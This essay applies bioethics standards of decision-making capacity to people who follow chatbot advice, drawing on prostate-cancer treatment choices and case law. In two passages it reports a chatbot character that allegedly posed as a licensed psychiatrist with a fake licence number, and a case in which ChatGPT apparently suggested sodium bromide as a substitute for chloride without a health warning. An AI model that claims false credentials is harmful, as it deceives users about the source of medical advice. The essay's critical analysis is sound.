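# Judging whether a person's reliance on AI advice is competent

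## What is being judged when someone follows AI advice

A person who asks an AI system what to do and then does it has relied on its advice. A doctor whose patient arrives with a chatbot's plan, a court, or the same person looking back a year later may have to judge whether that was a competent decision or plain deference to a machine. Occasions for this judgment are already common in medicine. TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health-policy research group, which found that about a third of adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

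Since the 1970s, bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and research, have asked a closely related question about when doctors must accept a patient's decision, even one the doctors think foolish. They have tried judging the result of the decision, how the patient made it, and whether the patient was able to make it at all. The debate developed around informed consent, which is where most of its vocabulary comes from.

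### Informed consent and its four conditions

Informed consent is the permission a patient gives before a doctor treats them, or a research subject gives before an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a capable adult who has not consented is wrong even when physicians recommend it and it would help the patient, setting aside cases of severe danger to third parties. An ancient Hippocratic text instead tells physicians to "conceal most things from the patient", and the belief that the doctor knows best survived into the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, then made the subject's voluntary consent essential in research, and consent became the rule in ordinary treatment over the same century.

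Many health professionals work from a four-part checklist, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* sets out:

1. The patient has the capacity to make the decision.
2. The doctor discloses all the relevant information.
3. The patient understands it.
4. The patient chooses voluntarily, for or against.

People often don't understand what has been disclosed to them. Many people who join clinical trials are told that the trial exists to produce knowledge but still believe that it exists to treat them, a mistake researchers call the therapeutic misconception. The requirement that consent be voluntary mainly rules out coercion, which most philosophers define, roughly, as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off unless they agree. A longer list by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, reproduced in a separate encyclopedia article also called *Informed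 Consent*, has seven elements. One of them, the recommendation of a plan, matters a good deal for AI. The list groups the recommendation with disclosure as part of the information that goes into consent, but a patient who takes the recommendation from a chatbot gets the two from different sources.

When doctors made the decisions, there was little need to know whether patients could have made them. Once patients began to decide, medicine needed a fair way to tell who was able to, and capacity became the test. An assessor who wrongly finds capacity leaves a patient without the protection they needed, and one who wrongly denies it takes away the patient's power to run their own life. Capacity usually consists of four abilities (understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice), which assessors judge for one decision at one time, so a patient whose medication makes them drowsy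 may lack capacity at noon and have it at four.

Writers use "capacity" and "competence" inconsistently. Some keep "capacity" for a clinician's finding and "competence" for a judge's, but clinicians' findings often carry legal weight without any court, and in Britain "capacity" is itself the legal term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on capacity uses the two interchangeably. For AI advice, it is enough to use "capacity" for the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time and "competent" as a verdict on the decision itself. People disagree about whether having capacity is sufficient for a decision to be competent, or whether the person must also have used that capacity adequately or chosen well.

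### Advice, reliance and deference

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a belief or an action to a person who keeps the final say. Software that refuses a loan on its own is therefore not an adviser. The final say comes in degrees, though. The law professor Glenn Cohen notes in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a hospital might show a doctor an AI recommendation merely as information, or make it a default that the doctor can depart from only by recording a reason or going before a committee. An insurer might pay only for the recommended treatment. The harder it is to reject a recommendation, the less an assessor can learn about a person from the fact that they accepted it.

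Reliance means acting on the AI's recommendation. An observer can see reliance but not trust, which is a state of mind. People can rely on an adviser they distrust, for example when they have nobody else to ask.

Deference is narrower than reliance. A person defers when they adopt a verdict because the adviser gave it, not because they have judged the reasons for it. If two people follow the same recommendation, one after working through the reasons and finding them good and the other without examining them, both rely on it but only the second defers. There is nothing shameful in deferring. Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that people defer to doctors, lawyers and auditors all the time without grasping most of their reasons, and that rejecting a better judgement for one's own worse one is also a mistake.

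A person defers uncritically to AI advice if they would still follow it when there were signs that it was wrong or outside what the adviser does well. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what the person would have done in other circumstances. When the advice is sound and no warning sign appears, critical and uncritical followers behave identically, so an assessor who sees only the act cannot tell them apart.

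### Why a non-human adviser reopens the question

Patients have always followed advice they could not check. Licensing, a duty of care, and professional boards that hear complaints give them some protection. Courts are still deciding whether chatbot users have anything comparable.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to fictional characters. NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that the complaint concerns a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator wrote to Emilie that he felt sad and empty. The chatbot allegedly brought up depression, offered an assessment, claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a licence number, which was fake. The company declined to comment on the suit, but told NPR that its characters are fictional,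 that every chat carries a disclaimer, and that users should not rely on the characters for professional advice.

That suit may be the easy case. Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Cohen, in The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, observe that it rests on the false claim to a licence. It alleges no injury and does not dispute the clinical accuracy of the replies. Most chatbots make no such claim, so a regulator has to show that a conversation amounted to practising medicine, which is hard when people also use the same chatbot for homework and small talk.

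The companies' own rules do not fill the gap. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, forbid anyone to build tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", or to imply that the AI holds credentials. These rules bind the people who use and build on OpenAI's models. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* interprets an earlier wording as a way to shift liability to users. Plaintiffs are testing this in court, and CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law in advising a man on his mental health treatment. Regulators are at an even earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, raised the idea of a competency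 assessment for devices built on generative AI, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the FDA's paper is a request for comments and not yet even draft guidance.

A doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk ought to try to explain it again. With a consumer chatbot, it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for noticing such a misunderstanding. The user then has to do more of the work of meeting the four conditions. This could be a reason to judge the user more strictly, because they should have taken more care, or more leniently, because it is unfair to hold them responsible for safeguards nobody supplied.

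AI advisers also differ from human ones in their fluency. People judge a human adviser partly by how the adviser behaves when a question is beyond their expertise. Lange argues that AI systems lack these markers of failure, since they show no hesitation, no self-doubt and no reasoning that a layperson can follow. This seems right for a system that reads scans and returns a label, but too strong for chatbots, which do write caveats and give reasons. Still, chatbots write just as fluently when their reasons are bad. If the complaint is accurate, the Emilie transcript shows a chatbot giving an invented licence number as smoothly as a real one.

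A flaw in a widely used model also reaches everyone who asks it a similar question, whereas a bad doctor harms that doctor's patients. The Emilie character alone had logged about 45,500 interactions by mid-April 2026. A patient who asks a friend doesn't get an independent second opinion if the friend asks the same model.

People who follow AI advice often lack the usual evidence about the adviser. That doesn't make the advice worse than a doctor's, and in some narrow tasks, such as reading certain medical images, it may be better.

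### An invented case: Daniel

Daniel is a hypothetical patient, but his illness is common and the medical facts are real. He is 66 and has low-risk prostate cancer. The European Association of Urology (EAU) defined this in 2026 as a tumour of the lowest grade that appears confined to the prostate on rectal examination, with a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) below 10 nanograms per millilitre. He must choose between surgery to remove the prostate and active surveillance. His urologist has explained both and would accept either. Daniel types his results into a general-purpose chatbot, which recommends surveillance, and he follows the recommendation. The case does not specify how hard he questioned it or how much he understood.

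*The contemporary management of prostate cancer*, a 2025 review, describes surveillance as close monitoring that defers or avoids curative treatment and aims to catch any progression to a higher-risk cancer while radical treatment is still possible. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) says it is now the preferred first strategy for suitable men with low-risk disease and a long enough life expectancy. The paper reports on Canary PASS, a study that followed 2,155 men under surveillance. Over ten years, an estimated 49% went on to have treatment, 1.4% developed metastases and 0.1% died of prostate cancer.

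There is still a case for surgery. The British ProtecT trial randomised 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of 15 years, 3.1% of the monitored men and 2.2% of those assigned to surgery had died of prostate cancer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But metastases had appeared in 9.4% of the monitored men and only 4.7% of the surgery group. These figures probably overstate Daniel's risk, because over a third of the participants had cancers above low risk and the monitoring relied mostly on PSA tests, without today's MRI scans. In a large Ontario cohort of men with low-grade cancer, prostate cancer survival was also about one percentage point lower under surveillance than after immediate treatment. However, *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* summarises six years of ProtecT data in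 which surgery harmed sexual function and continence more than monitoring did.

The chatbot's advice agrees with current medical opinion, though a well-informed man might still reasonably turn it down. Daniel's case is a useful test because we can't tell from the quality of the advice whether something is wrong with his reliance on it.

### Two decisions

Cohen opens with a hypothetical patient whose illness is almost the same as Daniel's. A physician recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains it at length, but never mentions that the recommendation came from an AI system. Cohen reads American law as generally not holding the physician liable for the silence, with possible exceptions, such as when the patient asked. In this hypothetical, the doctor relied on the AI and the patient relied on the doctor. Daniel consulted the chatbot himself and made two decisions: whether to rely on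 it for this question, and what to do about his cancer.

Informed consent covers the decision about the cancer. The urologist has to disclose the options and must not operate without valid consent. No such procedure covers the decision to rely on the chatbot.

Choosing a treatment and deciding whether to rely on the chatbot require different knowledge. To choose a treatment, Daniel needs to understand the chance that the cancer will spread, the risk of incontinence and the years of repeat testing. To decide whether to rely on the chatbot, he needs some idea of what it does well, whether it had all his results, and what a mistake would look like. A retired surgeon could know a great deal about prostatectomy and not know that a chatbot can make up a licence number.

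The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent reports that some philosophers think consent can be valid when a patient knows their own understanding is poor and prefers the treatment anyway. By the same reasoning, Daniel could competently leave the medical weighing to an adviser, as long as he knows he is doing so and has some reason to choose that adviser. He can delegate less of the judgment about how much a small extra risk of metastasis matters compared with his sex life, because that depends on him and the chatbot has only what he typed to go on.

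The fact that a man's choice of treatment is defensible is weak evidence that he chose his source of advice well, though the two decisions are easy to confuse. Surveillance is defensible for a man with his results whether he got the idea from a urology guideline, a chatbot or a coin toss.

### Two verdicts

An assessor who reviews Daniel's decision might conclude that he was unable to make it, or that he was able to make it but relied badly on the AI's advice. These findings have very different consequences.

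If a patient lacks capacity, the authority to decide passes to someone else, usually a relative. The judgment about capacity is all-or-nothing because somebody has to have the final say, and it can lead to treatment the patient refused. The relative should still weigh the patient's wishes, but those wishes no longer settle the matter. In Daniel's case, the relative might well choose surveillance too.

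If he had capacity and was careless, the decision is normally still his. The urologist can argue with him, explain again or suggest another opinion, but operating without his consent could amount to battery. The entry on consent gives a harder example, in which a capable patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to correct it. His refusal is plainly uninformed, yet current practice still forbids forcing the operation on him. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Joel Feinberg have defended intervention in somewhat similar cases, arguing that a choice made in serious error may not express what the person rationally wants, or may not be voluntary enough to bind others.

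Asking a chatbot for advice is not enough to show that someone lacks the capacity to decide, but an assessor who disapproves of chatbots will be somewhat inclined to go from "he relied badly" to "he could not decide". Doctors once often assumed that patients lacked capacity if they rejected treatment the doctors thought beneficial. Clinicians now treat it as a basic principle that a choice against medical advice is not enough to show incapacity.

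## Choosing between outcome, process and capacity standards

The rule that patients may reject medical advice without losing the right to decide is fairly recent. In the 1970s American judges and psychiatrists used several tests of competence, often without making clear which one they meant. The psychiatrist Loren Roth, with Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz, sorted them into five in *Tests of competency to consent to treatment* (1977):

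1. The patient shows a choice, for instance by saying yes or no.
2. The choice has a "reasonable" outcome.
3. The patient chooses for "rational" reasons.
4. The patient is able to understand the relevant facts.
5. The patient actually understands them.

The same person can pass some of these tests and fail others. Daniel, the prostate patient who took a chatbot's recommendation of surveillance, passes the first because he tells his urologist what he wants, and the second because surveillance is a sound option for a man with his results. Whether he passes the other three depends on his reasons and his understanding, which the example leaves open. Roth and colleagues compared the search for a single test to the search for the Holy Grail. They found that the circumstances in which someone questioned a patient's competence determined which tests were emphasized and which were played down.

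In 1982 a US presidential commission on medical ethics tied capacity to whether patients can understand the relevant information, communicate with the people caring for them, and reason about the alternatives in light of fairly stable values. In its 1993 consultation paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making*, the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, considered a test of function, a test of rationality, and whether to require a mental disorder. In 1995 the Law Commission chose the functional test. It rejected a status test, which judges capacity by the group someone belongs to, such as people with a given diagnosis, and an outcome test, which judges it by what the person chose. Boyle's *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity* quotes the Commission's objection that the outcome approach "penalises individuality and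 demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". Parliament put the functional approach into the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which people lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

Status tests, which judge people by the group they belong to, have few defenders left because they misjudge so many people. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 68% of patients with learning disabilities and 44% of nursing home residents. An assessor who went by the label alone would wrongly take the decision away from about a third of the first group and more than half of the second, and would miss the 2.8% of healthy elderly adults who also lacked capacity. People still apply status tests to AI use, usually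 by assuming that old or untrained people can't use it sensibly, though a computer scientist can also follow a chatbot's tax advice blindly.

### Two questions inside the functional test

Boyle explains "function" in one place as a person's decision-making ability and in another as the process by which the person made a decision. This ambiguity rarely causes trouble in a hospital, because a psychiatrist finds out whether a patient can weigh risks by watching the patient weigh some. But a person can have an ability without using it, and with AI advice that distinction matters a good deal.

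Fogal and Schwan borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who says he is able to golf, but not while he is in his office. He has the general ability to golf but lacks the specific ability to do it at that moment. Capacity is a specific ability, so a person can gain or lose it within a day. But someone with the capacity to compare two cancer treatments might not bother to do so.

The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp wrote that someone "who is competent to choose may not 'competently choose'", and recommended not using the word in the second way, to describe how well a person chooses. *Constructing Competence* (1996), a study of American competence law by Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, quotes both the remark and the recommendation with approval. The recommendation makes sense if the only question is who gets to decide, but it makes less sense for AI advice, where nearly all users plainly have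 capacity and the interesting failures are in how they use it.

The functional test therefore splits into two standards. Under a capacity standard, the assessor looks for the abilities the decision required, whether or not the person used them well. Under a process standard, the assessor looks at how the person reached the decision. The third option, an outcome standard, was rejected by the Law Commission but is still worth considering because people resort to it when something has gone wrong.

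### Judging by the outcome

"Outcome" can mean what someone chose or what resulted from the choice. Doctors usually assess capacity before treatment, so the argument in medicine is mostly about the choice. People often assess reliance on AI after they know the result, which can make a sensible decision that ended badly look careless. Experimenters who count reliance as appropriate whenever the advice was correct are also using an outcome standard.

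The main objection to an outcome standard is that it violates value neutrality, the requirement that a test of capacity leave room for unusual choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on capacity gives the example of a patient on long-term dialysis who cannot have a transplant and accepts death because she finds her life unbearable. Most dialysis patients choose otherwise, but that is no reason to think she has reasoned badly. Other patients refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. In both cases, doctor and patient disagree about what matters, and a doctor who takes the disagreement as a sign of incapacity is replacing the patient's values with his own. Berg and colleagues, who left the outcome standard out of their own list, add that "reasonable" tends in practice to mean whatever most patients choose, which biases the test towards accepting treatment.

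Two people can also make the same choice but differ in capacity, so an assessor learns little from the choice alone. In *Re C*, an English case of 1994, a man with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. The judge found that he could take in the information, believe it and weigh it, and upheld his refusal. The encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with dementia who also refused amputation for gangrene. She could repeat what the surgeons had told her, but she kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. She may well lack capacity to refuse, because she doesn't believe that the facts apply to her.

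Charles Culver, a psychiatrist, and Bernard Gert, a philosopher, think that judgments of competence sometimes have to consider outcomes. They describe a severely depressed patient whom no other treatment has helped and who refuses electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure. She once agreed to it and got better, but now she is so frightened of it that she would rather die. Refusing is the best way to get what she currently wants most, so her reasoning is coherent, and she would pass any test that checks only whether her beliefs, aims and choice fit together. Fear may have changed her priorities, but that is hard to prove, and the priorities are still hers. Culver and Gert would still find her incompetent, because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational.

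The "most reasonable people" standard is appealing but unreliable. It might protect the patient who refuses blood, since religious tolerance is widespread, but it is much less clear whether it would protect the dialysis patient. People disagree deeply about how much suffering justifies giving up treatment, so a test that accepts only one answer would let the majority overrule everyone else.

Whiting, in *Evaluating Medico-Legal Decisional Competency Criteria*, accepts that the frightened patient has a serious shortcoming as a decision-maker but denies that the law should therefore remove her authority to decide. He argues that because legal criteria of competence limit state interference, they must be proportionate (they do no more harm than good across everyone they affect) and necessary (no more acceptable way of protecting people is available). A criterion broad enough to class her as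 incompetent would do the same to a great many others. He observes that liberal states mostly let people gamble for high stakes, even when the gamblers themselves might agree that they would be better off if stopped.

Whiting's argument settles who should decide, at least if one shares his liberal premises, but not whether the patient decided well. It also loses much of its force when nobody stands to lose authority. A man looking back on his reliance on a chatbot can call it a bad decision without infringing his own liberty. Value neutrality still means he shouldn't call it bad merely because other people want different things from life, but he can fairly ask whether it served his own goals.

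Even courts haven't entirely stopped considering the outcome of a patient's choice. In 1992 Lord Donaldson held in *Re T* that an unusual choice matters only if there are other reasons to doubt the patient's capacity, in which case it "may then tip the balance". Five years later, in *Re MB*, Lady Justice Butler-Sloss held that panic and irrationality do not amount to incompetence but may be evidence of it. More recently, an English judge in 2015 and an Australian one in 2018 declared the outcome irrelevant. The Australian cited *Re T* in support, which is odd because Lord Donaldson had allowed the outcome some weight. Boyle thinks the recent judges are wrong about the law, since the older appeal decisions still stand. He also argues that no assessor can completely ignore the outcome, and would rather manage its influence.

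Boyle's position also seems right for AI advice, where a strange or harmful result is a good reason to look into how someone relied on a chatbot. But good results don't prompt the same investigation. If Daniel had asked the chatbot one lazy question and done well on surveillance, nobody would ask how he decided, and he might use the same method for a question on which the chatbot was very unreliable.

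### Judging by the person's abilities

The capacity standard avoids most of these problems, and its critics mainly complain that it passes people it shouldn't. Their best-known evidence comes from a small study of anorexia nervosa by Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and colleagues. The researchers interviewed ten young women at length about their illness, their wish to lose weight and what might lead them to refuse treatment. They also tested the women with the MacCAT-T, a widely used interview that clinicians score for the four abilities. The women did about as well as healthy people on understanding and reasoning. Yet most of them meant to go on losing weight, and they said that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends, education, work or life itself. One said "I didn't mind dying", and explained that she didn't really want to die but that losing weight was more important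 to her.

Ten patients are too few to show how common this is, but later work has also found that people with severe anorexia often pass the usual tests. Many people intuitively think that someone starving herself to death because of a mental disorder lacks the ability to decide about treatment. If she passes the tests, either the four abilities are not enough for competence or the intuition is wrong.

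Tan and her colleagues suggested that the problem is "pathological values", meaning values caused by the disorder itself. This would distinguish patients with anorexia from a Jehovah's Witness, whose values are equally unusual but come from a religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several difficulties with the idea. Tan's group would need to explain how a value with a bad origin impairs decision-making, since the origin alone isn't enough. All patients with anorexia value thinness in this way, so the proposal comes close to declaring them all incompetent by diagnosis, as the status test does. The proposal is also circular. Psychiatrists define anorexia partly by an intense desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire explains little.

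Some critics reply that the values can't show incapacity because they leave the four abilities intact. This assumes that only those four abilities matter, which is the point in dispute. Whiting has a better answer. Some of these patients will fail the existing tests when examined carefully. For the rest, many countries have separate mental health laws that let doctors treat people who are a danger to themselves because of a mental disorder, whether or not they have capacity. If those laws are adequate, there is no need to stretch the capacity test and risk judging people incapable when their values are merely eccentric. He concedes that mental health law has its own problems, including the charge that it discriminates more than capacity law does.

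Hope and his colleagues later offered a different account of what goes wrong, which is relevant to anyone's explanation of a decision. A patient may feel fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. She refuses because of the feeling. When her doctor asks for a reason, she can't offer a belief she doesn't hold, so she says she would rather risk death than gain weight. On this account, she had no such settled preference before the conversation and produced it because the doctor wanted a rational argument. The doctor then records that her reasoning is consistent and her values are unusual.

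The modest lesson of the anorexia cases for AI advice is that passing an ability test shows only that a person could have decided well. Most people who rely carelessly on chatbots have no disorder and no strange values, and a psychiatrist would find nearly all of them capable. The capacity standard correctly leaves them the authority to decide, but it gives almost no help in judging whether they relied on the advice well.

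### Judging by how the person decided

Under a process standard, unlike a capacity standard, an assessor can fault a capable person who accepted a recommendation without thinking about it. A process standard is also more value-neutral than an outcome test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good process is usually taken to require that a person has consistent relevant beliefs and values, can rank their aims and revise the ranking as things change, and picks the option that best serves those aims. Two people with opposite values can both meet these requirements and choose differently.

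A standard for how well a person reasons would be far too demanding as a test of who may decide. Writers on capacity have mostly left "reasoning" vague because they worry that any precise standard would disqualify a large share of adults. *Re MB* confirms that a person with capacity may refuse treatment for irrational reasons "or for no reason at all". The Mental Capacity Act requires only that people be able to use or weigh the information, and sets no standard for how well they must do so.

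The process is also hard to observe. An assessor usually has to rely on the person's own account, given afterwards to somebody who wants a justification, and Hope's patients show how such accounts can arise. The problem may be worse with chatbots, which supply fluent reasons along with the recommendation. Daniel could recite three good arguments for surveillance that he never considered before he agreed to it. People also tend to see emotion as a bad influence on decisions they dislike and a good influence on those they approve of, so assessors can easily end up judging the outcome while calling it a judgment of the process.

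The process standard is still useful for judging reliance, but the assessor should look for evidence from the time, such as the questions the person asked the chatbot or a call to a doctor, and should decide what counts as good practice before learning the result. The capacity standard remains the right one for deciding who has the final say. But when someone with capacity has followed AI advice, the assessor has to judge whether they did so competently by looking at how they went about it.

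### Objections to testing capacity at all

Two groups of critics would reject even this division of labour. The first is the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty of that name. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014) rejected status, outcome and functional tests as grounds for denying anyone legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. The committee holds that mental capacity, the skill with which people make decisions, varies from person to person and should have no bearing on legal standing. It objects that people apply the functional test unequally to those with disabilities, and that the test assumes an assessor can see accurately into somebody else's mind. It argues that states should support people in making their own decisions and stop appointing others to decide for them.

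Both complaints have some merit. English law does confine its test to people with an impairment of the mind or brain, and *Taking capacity seriously* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019), a study of ten years of disputes in England's Court of Protection, stresses how hard it is to apply the law's neat concepts to the full range of real people. But support can't always enable someone to decide, most obviously when a patient is in a coma. The committee says others should then act on the best interpretation of what the person would want. Somebody still has to judge when support is no longer enough, and that judgment looks very much like a finding of incapacity. Boyle reports that every law reform body in the English-speaking world that examined the committee's position declined to adopt it and kept some form of substitute decision-making. This shows how governments' advisers received the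 argument, but doesn't refute it.

The Australian Law Reform Commission has addressed part of the objection. Under its principles, nobody may infer inability from a disability, and an assessor must consider what a person can do with whatever support is available. A chatbot can be one of those supports. If a woman with a learning disability uses one to turn a hospital letter into plain English, it would be wrong to hold that against her.

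The committee objects to taking away people's rights, and a finding that a capable person relied badly on a chatbot does not take away any. But the objection applies to any assessor who would treat heavy use of AI as a reason to doubt a disabled person's capacity.

Fogal and Schwan make nearly the opposite objection. They think it is sometimes right to overrule patients, and that the concept of decision-making capacity hides the reasons for doing so. They ask the reader to imagine two 40-year-olds, Hansel and Gretel, who both have moderate paranoia and mania and an infected toe that doctors want to amputate. Each distrusts the doctors, partly out of paranoia, and refuses. The two have identical abilities and face equally complex choices. The only difference is that Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat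 Gretel's. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal.

The standard approach delivers this result because it demands more ability when the stakes are higher, so that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. Fogal and Schwan draw three criticisms from the case:

- Capacity is supposed to track autonomy, the power to govern oneself by one's own beliefs and values. Hansel governs himself exactly as well as Gretel does, so it must be tracking something else as well.
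- Doctors who overrule Hansel are acting paternalistically, for his own good and against a choice as autonomous as Gretel's. Saying that he "lacks capacity" disguises this.
- A finding of capacity can't justify giving a patient the final say, because the assessor has already weighed autonomy against welfare in order to reach it. The finding merely restates the conclusion.

One could try to avoid the problem by using the same threshold whatever the stakes. Hansel and Gretel would then both have capacity or both lack it, and Fogal and Schwan think either result would be wrong about one of them. Or one could say that Hansel's choice is a little autonomous, but not enough to deserve respect. But Gretel's choice is no more autonomous than his, and amputation would be better for her too, so it is hard to say why anyone should respect her refusal. Fogal and Schwan would replace capacity with a validated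 measure of how autonomous a decision is, which doctors would weigh openly against the patient's welfare and values. Above some level, which most adults would reach, the patient's decision would stand regardless.

The argument is good, but it depends on both verdicts. It gives someone who would let Hansel refuse no reason to abandon a fixed threshold. Whiting applies proportionality to the legal criteria as a whole rather than to each patient, which suggests another reply. A simple rule that gives the wrong answer about Hansel might still protect more people than weighing each case individually. Given medicine's history of overriding refusals, a clear rule against doing so has some value even if its philosophical basis is untidy. Fogal and Schwan believe that doctors could write down their reasons without mentioning capacity, and they leave the new measure of autonomy for future work. Until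 that measure exists, hospitals will still need some way to reach a yes-or-no answer.

Their demand for openness is worth adopting in the meantime. If an assessor thinks a person was able to judge a chatbot's advice, but that the danger was too great to let them act on it, the assessor should state the two judgments separately.

### Sodium bromide in place of salt

In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk published a case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. The three standards lead to different judgments of the patient it describes. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric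 hold. He had bromism, a form of poisoning common when doctors prescribed bromide as a sedative. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of roughly 7.

Once he had improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

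The man who took bromide failed by the outcome standard, even if we judge the outcome by his own values. He wanted to be healthier and made himself seriously ill.

He probably met the capacity standard, at least at the start. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and nothing in his history suggests that he was unable to understand a warning about bromide or to look one up. He wrongly believed that it was safe to eat, but a mistake of fact is different from an inability to understand the facts. Bromide affects the mind, though, and he renewed his decision each time he salted a meal with it, so he may have had capacity when he began the experiment and lost it later. His condition in the emergency department is therefore poor evidence of his capacity when he made the original decision. The hold doesn't establish that he lacked capacity even in hospital, since such holds normally depend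 on danger or inability to care for oneself.

His process looks poor. He ate an industrial chemical for months, and the report mentions no attempt to check with a doctor or a reference book first. How far this was a failure of reliance on AI depends on what ChatGPT told him, and the doctors never saw the conversation. They guessed from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now long out of date. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

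That test shows that a ChatGPT model could give such an answer, but not that the man got it, because answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. According to the case report, the substitution he had read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT never recommended that he eat bromide, and he made the mistake of applying a fact about chemistry to his diet. He may not have deferred to anyone, since he had his own theory and found something that seemed to fit it. If instead he asked what to put on his food and got bromide without a caution, he followed a dangerous recommendation, and much more of the fault lies with ChatGPT. Either way, he would have fallen just as ill, and the same psychiatrist would have judged him to have capacity on the day he started. Only the chat log could show which happened.

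## Setting how demanding the standard should be

A man who starts eating sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT takes a much bigger risk than one who asks it which brand of salt to buy, so it seems natural to expect more care from the first man. English judges have said something similar about patients. *Re T*, the 1992 case in which Lord Donaldson allowed an unusual choice to tip the balance, also contains the line "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Bioethicists have argued since the 1980s about whether this makes sense and, if so, what should increase with the stakes.

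### The sliding scale

The ethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale of competence in the mid-1980s. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, reproduce it in order to attack it. It has three levels:

| Level | Medical situation | What the patient must show |
|---|---|---|
| One | The treatment is safe and very beneficial, and there are few alternatives | Awareness of the situation and a "yes", with no test of understanding |
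| Two | The diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or there are real alternatives | An understanding of the risks and outcomes of each option, and a decision that draws on it |
| Three | The patient's choice threatens their life and looks irrational to doctors and the public | Reasons that connect the medical facts to the patient's own values, and that are not purely private or idiosyncratic |

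Daniel, the prostate patient, is at level two because his urologist has offered him two reasonable options. He has to understand what could happen to him under surveillance and after surgery, not just agree to surveillance.

Buchanan and Brock defended a more general rule in *Deciding for Others* (1986) and again in a 1989 book with the same title. Their risk-related standard demands more of the decision-maker as the possible harm of the chosen option grows. An assessor compares the likely benefits and harms of the patient's choice, as other people would judge them, with those of the alternatives. The patient needs only minimal ability to make a choice that is substantially better than the alternatives, but a great deal to make one that is substantially worse.

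Buchanan and Brock think such a standard strikes the best balance between freedom and protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on capacity explains the reasoning. A society that valued only free choice would honour any choice a patient managed to express, without testing capacity. Any test therefore gives up some freedom to protect people whose abilities are impaired, so it seems reasonable to give up a little more when a mistake could kill the patient than when it couldn't.

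Defenders also argue that a single fixed threshold would be worse for freedom. If hospitals set it high enough for refusing a life-saving operation, many people with mild dementia would lose the right to agree to an antibiotic. With a threshold low enough for the antibiotic, some patients would die because they refused an operation they barely understood.

Many clinicians already work this way. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists who assess patients in general hospitals, several said they raise the threshold for capacity as the risk increases. One case concerned a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing. An assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The two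 assessors may have judged her abilities differently, but the finding seems to have changed more because of the new information about choking than because of anything new about her.

### Competent to accept but not to refuse

Under a risk-related standard, a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, an odd consequence that Buchanan and Brock foresaw and accepted. For example, an otherwise healthy patient may need a safe operation to save her life. Accepting it carries little risk, so she needs little ability to make that choice, but she needs much more to refuse because refusing would probably kill her. If her abilities fall between those two levels, she is competent only to accept.

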